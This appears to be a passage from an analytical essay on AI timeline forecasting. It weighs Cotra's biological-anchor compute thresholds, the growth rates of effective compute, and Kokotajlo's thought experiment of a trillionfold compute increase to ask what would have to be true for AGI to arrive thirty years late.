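Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the premise that, to transform the economy, a model would need to learn new jobs and new fields of research about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution probably gave animals this ability by selecting for it over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need samples of similar length.

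The horizon could turn out shorter in several ways. A teacher can reward an action at once if she knows it will lead to a good result later, as parents do when they praise a child for finishing homework. People also break long decisions into short steps of reasoning, and a model could learn those steps. Sometimes a short horizon is enough. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, though a typical game lasts twenty, because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

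If training has to mix several horizons, the compute required depends on the share of examples at each horizon, which nobody has measured. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fraction q of the training examples teaches skills that take a second, the same fraction of the remainder teaches skills on the next timescale up, and so on to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the overall horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000, and raises the compute requirement by the same factor.

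*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that evidence has since ruled out the shortest horizon. It relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, based on how long the task takes people. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and it isn't AGI. But METR's horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes how long it takes to get feedback during training. Her short-horizon estimate is 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run. Nobody has tried a run that large, so the failure of smaller ones to produce AGI doesn't refute her estimate.

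### The genome and evolution

A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than it would take to list the strength of every connection in a brain. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra's genome threshold therefore keeps the speed of 10^16 FLOP/s but assumes only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte. With a horizon of around five years, she gets a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

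No such design exists, and each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, instead of the usual 1 to 100. Cotra thinks researchers would already be using networks like this if they were easy to make. She also notes that a mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. If genome size determined how much compute learning to learn takes, training a model that picks up new video games as fast as a person would have cost under $3 million. Nobody had built one by 2020, despite various attempts. Cotra finds the genome more believable as a rough guide to how many of a normal network's training examples need a long horizon.

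The evolution threshold counts the operations in every animal's nervous system since neurons first appeared:

1. Neurons emerged roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 nematodes, or small worms, are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform slightly less, and for most of evolution there were no people.
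3. The total is 10^16 × 10^25 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's report puts this threshold at 10^41 FLOP in both its summary and its derivation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mistakenly gives it as 10^45, which is ten thousand times too large. People who have calculated the threshold disagree by less than that. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt use an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics to suggest an upper bound of 1.8 × 10^40, a little under a fifth of Cotra's figure.

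Evolution was an inefficient way to find intelligence. Ecology set the size of animal populations, which were probably much larger than the search required, and luck often decided which animals survived. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, which should be enough time for evolution to achieve almost nothing. She treats evolution's total compute as close to an upper limit on the amount needed, though she allows about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more.

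The sum could also be too low, because it covers nervous systems but not the world the animals lived in. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that world too, which might take more compute than simulating the brains.

### The lag on each threshold

The table counts years up to October 2026. It dates the speed thresholds by known machines, including Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith puts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. For thresholds that nobody is known to have reached, it gives the remaining gap in orders of magnitude, measured from New Carlisle for speeds and from Grok 4 for training totals.

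| Threshold | Amount | Reached, or orders of magnitude missing | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina scaling | 10^14 operations/s | by 2005 (Blue Gene/L) | about 21 years |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2008 (Roadrunner) | 18 years |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 FLOP/s | by 2020 (Fugaku) | at least 6 years |
| Carlsmith, under 10% that more is needed | 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.2 missing | not begun |
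| Brain lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | 2021 or 2022 | 4 or 5 years |
| Brain lifetime, Cotra's first adjustment | 10^27 FLOP | 0.3 missing | not begun, or only just |
| Brain lifetime, Cotra's second adjustment | 10^28 FLOP | 1.3 missing | not begun |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 4.3 missing | not begun |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 6.8 missing | not begun |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 7.8 missing | not begun |
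| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 11.3 missing | not begun |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 14.3 missing | not begun |

None of the thresholds in the table could have produced a thirty-year lag yet, because the earliest was crossed in 2005. The lag would reach thirty years in 2035 for Moravec's threshold and in 2051 or 2052 for the brain-lifetime threshold.

If Huang and Brockman were right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, Cotra's thresholds of 10^31 FLOP and above were almost certainly too high for AGI, since even the fivefold trend would have produced a run of only about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Those thresholds could still have been right for the methods available in 2020, because methods have improved since.

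For the same reason, the missing orders of magnitude overstate how far there is to go.

### Equal operations, unequal ability

All of these thresholds are guesses, though some have better evidence than others. The synapse count is based on measurement, for example, while the horizon length rests mostly on analogy. Even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't settle how much compute is enough, because two systems can do the same amount of computing and differ greatly in what they can do.

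Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. These models came out within months of one another and work in broadly similar ways. If we can't tell from compute which of them is more capable, it's hard to see how we could use the brain's operation count to predict the ability of a machine built on different principles.

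In the exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec wrote that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as trillions of operations a second. He expected robots to build up this foundation in stages, as animals did. His threshold of 10^14 operations a second does not account for the work of building it.

The estimates could also be too high, since a machine might need far fewer operations than a brain. Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, not the minimum needed, and he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would work.

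Cotra draws one prediction from her framework that people could compare with the AI of the time. On her numbers, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw, but almost no observation would have been obviously inconsistent with it. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph, which no mouse can do, but it couldn't find food in a strange house, and nobody has a scale for measuring which of the two is more capable.

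## What would have to be true for a thirty-year lag

The gap between today's training runs and Cotra's larger thresholds shrinks as companies buy more compute and researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the physical compute in a training run by the efficiency gained from better methods since a base year. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If methods became three times as efficient each year after 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken 3^5 = 243 times as much compute, or about 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP is then about 2 orders of magnitude away instead of 4.3.

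### Turning the gap into years

The lag begins when the largest training run reaches a threshold of T FLOP. Suppose AGI would need 10^G times as much compute with that year's methods, so G is the gap in orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by a factor of g each year.

1. After t years, effective compute is T × g^t.
2. AGI arrives when this equals T × 10^G, which means g^t = 10^G.
3. Taking logarithms, t = G / log10(g).

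The result depends heavily on g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's and Davidson's models projected a g of 3.6, while Epoch AI's later data put it at 10.7. If spending and methods stayed fixed, cheaper chips alone would give a g of roughly 1.4.

At a rate of 3.6 times a year, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years, so a thirty-year lag needs a gap of about 17 orders of magnitude. At 10.7 times a year, each order of magnitude takes slightly less than a year, and the gap has to be about 31. At 1.4 times a year, each takes almost seven years, and a gap of 4.4 is enough.

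The next table counts the lag from 2021 or 2022, when training runs passed the brain-lifetime threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The requirements are for 2020 methods, which is close enough for this purpose.

| AGI requires | Gap in orders of magnitude | Lag at 1.4 times a year | Lag at 3.6 times a year | Lag at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP (brain lifetime, Cotra's second adjustment) | 4 | 27 years | 7 years | 4 years |
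| 10^31 FLOP (short horizon) | 7 | 48 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 3 × 10^34 FLOP (medium horizon) | 10.5 | 72 years | 19 years | 10 years |
| 10^38 FLOP (long horizon) | 14 | 96 years | 25 years | 14 years |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | 17 | 116 years | 31 years | 17 years |

If compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, AGI would lag by thirty years only if it needed as much compute as evolution used in total. If compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the same lag would require AGI to need 10^55 FLOP, a hundred trillion times what evolution used.

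In a later report for Open Philanthropy, the funder that also published Cotra's model, Davidson estimated a different gap in the same units. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. That increase of 4 orders of magnitude would take about four to seven years at the two faster rates.

The formula assumes that growth stays constant, and 17 orders of magnitude of growth can't all come from buying more chips. Cotra's 2020 prices work out at about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 a year for 31 years, a trillion-dollar training run would still fall short of 10^41 FLOP by a factor of about 30 million. To make up the difference, methods would have to improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is slower than the recent pace, but three decades is a long time to sustain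 it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for treating such rates as single fixed values instead of ranges that change over time, and the criticism applies even more to a formula with a single g.

Gains from better methods may also fail to carry over to AGI. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, Cotra based her estimate mainly on image classifiers, where many researchers could work directly on a clear benchmark. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. She also thought that halving such a model's compute requirement might take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. The 3.6 column shows the lag if none of the gain from methods carries over, because 3.6 times a year also happens to be Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone.

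A thirty-year lag could happen if AGI requires a very large amount of compute, if growth in compute stalls for a long time, or if AGI depends on a missing idea that more compute doesn't help anyone find.

### A very large requirement

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* considers a model that assigns a 20% chance to AGI needing more compute than evolution used. The model spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks while engineers debug it, to evolution's 10^41, so each order gets 4%. If a run worth 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms hasn't produced AGI, that rules out the lowest 8 orders, and the chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution used rises from 20% to about 29%.

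The original 20% was an assumption, and Davidson also tried a more conservative one, that AGI has only a 50% chance of arriving by the time developers match evolution's compute. A person could reasonably hold either. But even if AGI required as much compute as evolution used, the lag would be 17 years at the faster growth rate, so explaining a thirty-year lag this way also requires slow growth.

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* argues against very large compute requirements. He imagines that everybody's computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, so by 2020 developers can train models with 10^35 FLOP. He describes five projects they might try, including a game-playing network the size of a human brain and a simulation of evolution, and gives a 90% chance that transformative AI would result by the end of 2020. He reads Cotra's distribution as implying about 50%.

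His simulated evolution has to be a million times more efficient than the real one to fit the budget. He thinks this may be possible because the designers could start with large-brained land animals, make big brains need little food, and breed directly for intelligence. He points out that dog breeders get results much faster than natural selection does with wolves. If he is right, the gap from the brain-lifetime threshold falls from 17 orders of magnitude to 11, and the lag falls to 20 years at the slower rate or 11 years at the faster one.

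Kokotajlo acknowledges that the argument is mostly an appeal to the reader's intuition. He makes an exception for the possibility that transformative AI needs some special mental structure that only an enormous blind search could find. Someone who expects this cause to produce a thirty-year lag has to believe something like that.

AGI arriving at an effective compute of 10^30 FLOP would refute the large requirement. Most of the estimates above 10^31 assume that learning new jobs efficiently requires training with very slow feedback. Those estimates would lose most of their support if a model trained mainly on short tasks could learn an unfamiliar job with about as much practice as a person needs.

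### A stall in growth

A modest requirement can still produce a long lag if growth slows sharply early enough. The medium-horizon requirement is 10.5 orders of magnitude above the brain-lifetime threshold. Seven years of growth at 10.7 times a year, starting in 2022, would cover 7.2 of those orders. If growth then fell to 1.4 times a year, the rest would take about another 23 years, and AGI would arrive in about 2052.

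For this requirement, the collapse has to come by about 2029. It could come as late as about 2033 for the long-horizon requirement, but it had to come by about 2025 for the short-horizon one, and Epoch AI's spending figures show no sign that it did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. In Davidson's conservative case from 2021, the largest training run would cost only $100 million by 2036. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's total also covers experiments and serving customers, but forecasters have underestimated this spending before.

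If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to over $2.5 trillion in three years. Growth is therefore nearly certain to slow at some point, and some forecasters expect that soon.

A thirty-year lag requires progress in methods to stall as well as spending to slow. Suppose spending had stopped growing in 2022, while chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 3. Effective compute would still have grown by a factor of 4.2 a year and closed the medium-horizon gap in 17 years. A stall in methods is more plausible if researchers need ever larger experiments to improve them.

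This is the easiest of the three explanations to check over time. If effective compute is still growing about tenfold a year in 2030, a later stall in that growth can't extend the medium-horizon lag to thirty years.

### A missing idea

If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, the formula doesn't help. Existing methods might not reach AGI with any affordable amount of compute, but once somebody had the idea, AGI might need less compute than companies already own. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* introduces a forecasting model that the group built on this view. The model assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights, and it is meant to separate these from improvements that come from spending more on compute.

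The simplest model of the wait for one insight gives it the same chance p of being found each year. The chance that nobody has found it after n years is (1 − p)^n. If p is 2.3%, this falls to one half after thirty years, so the median wait is thirty years.

The wait could easily be much shorter or longer. There is about a one in four chance that someone finds the idea within 12 years, and about the same chance that it takes more than 60. If no one has found it after thirty years, the median wait from then on would still be another thirty.

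Davidson's 2021 forecast was more pessimistic than a thirty-year wait. His central forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A constant chance of 2.3% a year from 2020, which gives about even odds of AGI within thirty years, gives 31% by 2036. As Epoch AI explains, Davidson's basic framework also treats each year as a trial with a constant chance of producing AGI, but the chance is unknown, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. He deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be, using only the effort put in and the fact that it hadn't yet succeeded.

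The median wait depends heavily on the assumption that the chance is constant. If the chance instead starts at 2.3% and grows 20% a year along with research effort, it reaches about 12% in the tenth year, and the median wait falls to ten or eleven years.

Davidson gives a reason for keeping the yearly chance of AGI constant even as the number of researchers grows. In one version of his model, every 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI has the same chance of producing AGI. When the field grows at a steady percentage rate, the same number of these increases happens each year. He cites evidence that in the twentieth century research effort grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

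But a field that grows faster gets more of these increases each year. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson estimates AI's growth at about 11%, based on published papers. If 2.3% is the right chance for a field with typical growth, AI gets about 2.5 times as many increases a year, and the median wait is about twelve years. For the wait to stay at thirty years, the 2.3% must already account for AI's unusually fast growth.

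A long lag is more dependable if AGI requires several insights. Suppose it needs five, each takes six years on average, and nobody can start on one before finding the previous one. The average wait is thirty years and the median about 28, close to the single insight's median of thirty. But the chance of finishing within ten years is under 3%, compared with 21% for the single insight. If different groups can look for all five at once, the average wait for the last of them is only about fourteen years, so having to find them in sequence accounts for more than half of the thirty-year wait.

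We also need to know how many insights remain. Davidson found that splitting AGI into as many as a hundred independent parts raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. This was partly because he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, and partly because his model treated the number of parts already complete as unknown. "AGI needs many breakthroughs" is therefore a weak argument for a long wait unless most of the breakthroughs are still to come.

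### Would more researchers find it sooner?

Sandberg and Shulman thought extra researchers would help very little. They argued in *Why early singularities are softer* that 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. Experiments also take time to design and run, and researchers often need the results of one before they can plan the next.

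Sandberg and Shulman's comparison between 1,000 people and 10,000 is plausible, but it doesn't show that the lag will be long. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. The comparison then holds whenever λ is below 1. If λ is 0.9, ten times as many researchers work about eight times as fast and solve a thirty-year problem in less than four years. If λ is 0.5, they take nine or ten years. The extra people make little difference only if λ is about 0.1, when the problem takes 24 years.

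Adding more people to work in parallel brings diminishing returns. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this the "stepping on toes effect". Everyone agrees that the effect exists, but they disagree about how large it is.

Past growth in research can't easily settle it. Economists often use a model in which yearly progress is proportional to L^λ × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If L grows 4% a year, A eventually grows at 4% × λ / (1 − φ). All three of these combinations give growth of 2% a year:

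- λ = 1 and φ = −1: researchers work perfectly well in parallel, but ideas get harder to find.
- λ = 0.5 and φ = 0: extra researchers help somewhat, and past progress makes no difference.
- λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.8: extra researchers barely help, but each discovery makes later ones much easier.

If a constant number of researchers would take thirty years to solve a problem, ten times as many would take 3, 9.5 or 24 years respectively. Shulman and Sandberg's observation that progress hadn't kept up with the growth of computer science is consistent with all three.

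Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues for a stricter constraint than a low value of λ. He argues that research has a maximum speed at any given time, however many people join. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. In AI, a training run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter.

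This is a better version of the serial-bottleneck argument, but Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and other resources has usually held technology back more. He also expects the limit to rise as people invent better ways to divide research and combine the results. He is mainly concerned with what happens after AI automates research and the number of researchers grows enormously.

That growth could make a thirty-year forecast harder to defend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) estimates that once AI can do all of the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold, though it calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. A hundred times as many researchers would take three years to solve a thirty-year problem if λ is 0.5, and 19 years if λ is 0.1.

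*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research tends to get harder, but considers it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. That seems right, because so many researchers would leave a thirty-year wait unchanged only if working in parallel barely helped.

However, in the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two participants thought the difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. One observed that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Even a very large number of AI programmers wouldn't necessarily recognise those few.

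*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests whether AI's help is enough to keep progress accelerating by multiplying three responses: how much methods improve when research effort rises, how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its methods improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. On the paper's calibration, Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. With a severe serial bottleneck, more research effort would barely improve methods, so the product would stay below 1 however capable the AI became.

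Waiting for AGI is a poor test of whether an idea is missing, because if the yearly chance of AGI is 2.3%, there is a 79% chance that ten more years will pass without it. We would learn more if existing methods, scaled up, acquired the abilities that people now say require a new idea.

The serial bottleneck is easier to test. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. If ten times as many agents reached the same result in a third of the time, λ would be about 0.5 for that problem. That would be evidence against a severe bottleneck, but weaker evidence for AGI, because nobody can yet define that problem well enough to give it to the agents.

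## Whether more compute can replace missing ideas

A missing idea can hold up AGI for decades only if more compute neither helps researchers find it nor lets them manage without it. Kokotajlo argues that compute can do both. Researchers can have a computer generate and test far more designs than people could try by hand. They can also use more compute to build bigger networks and train them for longer, so that a cruder design, which requires fewer ideas, is good enough.

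He thinks making the problem easier is arguably the more important use of compute. He claims that with a powerful enough engine, many more designs for flying machines would work, so an inventor is more likely to hit on one of them. He doesn't claim that a design that fails will work if made bigger. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have flown with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

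If AGI turns out to be very hard to build with a brain-sized network and a human lifetime of training, Kokotajlo advises making the network ten times larger, training it ten times longer and trying again, as often as necessary. Each round takes a hundred times as much compute as the last. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, a new round becomes possible every 3.6 years, so a thirty-year lag would require about eight failed rounds in a row. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the same lag would require about fifteen.

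### The comparison with flight

In Kokotajlo's dialogue, Shorty and Longs have the same conversation twice, once about AI and once about flying machines in the late 1800s. In the 1800s version, Shorty says that the key variable is how much power an engine delivers for its weight, and that once engines beat bird muscle, somebody should manage to build a flying machine within a few years. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar for long distances without flapping or how they steer without crashing.

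These objections match the ones people make about AI. Brains probably learn by a different rule from neural networks, just as birds flap while aircraft designs use propellers. An AI might have to copy the chemistry inside a nerve cell, as a flying machine might have to copy the way air passes between feathers.

Kokotajlo had the hunch about engine power before he had any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The ratio improved steadily, and powered flight came at about the time it matched a bird's. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and tested many designs quickly. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane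 but not the decade in which it was invented.

The data have gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and for most of the steam engines he could find only the weight of the whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power relative to its weight. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the picture much, and he may well be right.

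A more serious problem is that this one case can't show whether flight was held back by engines or by ideas about control, because the Wrights worked out how to control a plane in the same few years that good enough engines appeared. If the engines had been ready in 1870, people might have been flying by 1875, or they might have waited thirty years for somebody to work out the steering.

The case also gives little support to the idea that spare power can replace insight, because the Wrights had hardly any. Their engine was only about as good as bird muscle, so the machine around it had to be fairly efficient. To illustrate a really crude design, Kokotajlo has to imagine engines a hundred times better. He describes a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity, a rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. He later admitted that the low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it stable,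 so even with those engines somebody would have had to work out how to balance it.

The comparison still supports a more modest point, which is that the brain would look as complicated as it does even if a simple network ten times its size, with ten times as much training, were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal more chances to die before it reproduced. Millions of animals were living and dying anyway, so evolving clever improvements took almost no extra resources. Brains also needed instincts that make animals reproduce, whether or not these make them more capable.

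So the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build. It's no evidence that a simple design exists, either.

### Other machines with living counterparts

Kokotajlo would like someone to study whether flight was typical of technologies with a biological counterpart. A few other cases give some idea of what such a study might find.

According to BIRD Lab, a research group at the University of California, Davis, many desirable characteristics of bird flight still elude aircraft designers, yet airliners cross oceans without them. Energy use in AI looks similar so far. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become remarkably capable using an extraordinary amount of energy, while brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less. Developers got this far without matching the brain's efficiency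 because they could pay for the electricity.

Very small flying machines have been harder to build. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT robot that can fly quickly and precisely without a laboratory motion-capture system. Houseflies routinely fly this way, but the robot came more than a century after the Wrights' first flight. At that weight, an engineer can't make up for a poor design with a bigger engine.

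AI is mostly in the same position as the airliner, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on a brain's power supply. Developers with enough money can make it larger than a brain and give it more energy. It is less clear whether they can give it more experience than a brain gets, because that depends on how much data exists.

The simulated worm is evidence that compute isn't always enough, since compute has been plentiful for years and the simulation still doesn't work. Flight was also a favourable example to choose. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests there are many ways to do it, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of.

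### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, turns the disagreement into a question about probability. The extra speed is twelve orders of magnitude, the "OOMs" of the title, and memory and communication improve to match. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP, so projects of that kind could now spend 10^35. He proposes five, to be finished by the end of 2020:

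- OmegaStar is a game-playing network the size of a human brain. He estimates that it would need at most 10^30 FLOP to play StarCraft as well as AlphaStar. The online shop Steam sells about 30,000 games, so learning all of them would take at most 3 × 10^34. The network would also practise predicting text, images and video, and would chat with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) starts as a language model with 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. At six operations per parameter for each piece, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Users then write a library of functions for it, such as splitting a question into parts or checking a claim, and a computer breeds agents that combine them. It runs 50,000 agents at a time for 100 million steps each, over 50,000 generations.
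- Crystal Nights is a simulation of evolution, sped up in the ways a breeder might choose. Animals could pass some of what they have learned directly to their offspring, and monoliths would hand out food to any animal that solved a puzzle.
- Skunkworks designs machines. It makes engineering simulations a million times more detailed, then tests 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations, which uses up the other factor of a million.
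- Neuromorph starts from a scan of somebody's brain and fills in the missing details at random. Simulating every neuron takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, and Kokotajlo allows 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year. Trying 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations brings the total to 10^35.

OmegaStar relies mostly on size, while Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph rely mostly on search. Amp uses both. By Kokotajlo's own figures, its search takes about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, which puts the project slightly over its compute budget, though the estimates are too rough for the excess to matter much.

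This kind of search has a precedent. Engineers used an evolutionary program to design antennas for a NASA spacecraft, and Kokotajlo reports that these performed far better than a contractor's designs. But a computer can calculate how well an antenna works from its shape. Nobody has a comparable formula for scoring general intelligence, so the designers of Crystal Nights would have to hope that their puzzles rewarded it.

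Kokotajlo says his 90% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2020 would be 99% if he ignored other people's opinions and the possibility of things he hadn't thought of. The 50% he attributes to Cotra comes from her median estimate of the compute needed with 2020 methods, which is about 10^35 FLOP.

He calculates the effect on the forecast from an answer of 80%, which he says should bring Cotra's median date forward by roughly ten years, from around 2050 to around 2040. A simple version of the calculation comes out close to this:

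1. Spread the 80% evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^35 FLOP, which gives each order about 6.7%.
2. The total reaches 50% after 7.5 orders, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.
3. The median requirement has fallen by 4.5 orders. At 3.6 times a year, effective compute grows that much in about eight years.

With his own answer of 90%, the same steps give nearly ten years. This result depends heavily on the even spread. Someone could agree that 10^35 FLOP has an 80% chance of being enough but think that almost all of that chance lies above 10^32, and their median would move by only about two years. But they would need a reason to expect success at 10^35 and failure with a thousandth of that compute, and it's hard to think of a good one for projects this speculative.

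### Inputs and outcomes

A reviewer of the essay liked its question but not its examples, which "describe inputs, not outcomes". Kokotajlo lists what people would do with the compute and leaves readers to imagine that the results would be spectacular. The complaint is easiest to see with Skunkworks, where he gives engineers much better simulations but doesn't say what they would discover. (He isn't sure that project would be a big deal himself.)

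The reviewer also scaled Amp down to GPT-3's compute budget, which would allow about 1,600 agents in each of 1,600 generations, with 10,000 steps per agent. If we don't know what this smaller search would produce, it's unclear why we should trust our impression of the larger one.

In his reply, Kokotajlo agreed that he could have done much more to argue that the projects would be transformative. He said he could have cited scaling laws, which describe how networks improve regularly as they grow, or argued that a network far larger than AlphaStar should be superhuman at every game. He left this out partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing convincing designs for AGI. He had hoped readers would explain why particular projects would fail. He mainly wanted to draw attention to the disagreement that most affected the forecast.

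This is a fair defence of the question but not of the 90%. A reader who has no idea what OmegaStar could do learns Kokotajlo's opinion and the size of the budget, but can't infer much about the result from either.

Neuromorph is the easiest project to test in miniature. The neuron model Kokotajlo uses takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, so the worm's 302 neurons need about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and simulating an hour of its life takes a little over 10^12 FLOP. Ten billion trials, the number he allows for the human brain, would take about 10^22 FLOP. That is less than GPT-3's training run used, and would have cost about $100,000 at 2020 prices. If a search on that scale couldn't find a realistic worm, it would be hard to believe that the human version would work. Simulating the worm's body and surroundings would take more compute, but so would simulating a human's.

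Estimates for such methods are still very loose. Kokotajlo, who isn't an AI scientist, expected his answers to overestimate what people could build in some ways and underestimate it in others. *What more compute does for brain like models* began as a reply to AI researcher Rohin Shah's comment on Kokotajlo's essay. It tries to estimate how much more compute than GPT-3 each approach would need, but describes the figures as only "vague guesses".

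Kokotajlo also said that he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, or 10^29 FLOP, though not with three. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Developers have built language models that search the web, write programs and manage copies of themselves, all things he had planned for Amp with a budget a million times larger. These systems haven't yet brought the transformation he imagined, one as large as the industrial revolution.

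This comparison makes the 2020 methods look better than they were, because the gains since then include new ideas as well as reductions in the compute needed. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck can fairly say that researchers had to find those new ideas.

### Learning from less data

The trillionfold gift of compute includes no extra data, and Amp would need 10^17 data points. Developers now routinely train models on trillions of words. Even ten trillion words would be ten thousand times too few, so Amp would need enough audio and video to make up the difference. Without that, more compute would help only if the model could learn more from the same data.

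People are much better at this than AI systems, but Kokotajlo thinks it would be a mistake to conclude straight away that AGI is far off. Aeroplanes work, even though a bird that wasted as much energy would soon die. Anyone who argues from something the brain has and AI lacks must show that transformative AI probably requires it, and that researchers won't work it out fairly quickly once they have large enough networks and enough compute to train them.

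He then builds a better version of the argument, drawing on Cotra:

1. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips. A system that learned these jobs much more slowly than a person would make many expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough.
2. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from as little data as people do, and they haven't succeeded.
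3. Bigger networks learn from less data, but the trend is too slow for a few more orders of magnitude to close the gap.
4. Using compute to search for a better learning method probably won't work either, because evolution needed an enormous search.
5. Efficient learning shouldn't require a brain-sized network. If researchers can't achieve it in small networks after decades of trying, one more decade and bigger networks shouldn't be enough.

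Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up plausible premises without checking them, and some seem false to him. He suspects somebody in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency or that nobody would soon learn to control them.

#### How large the gap is

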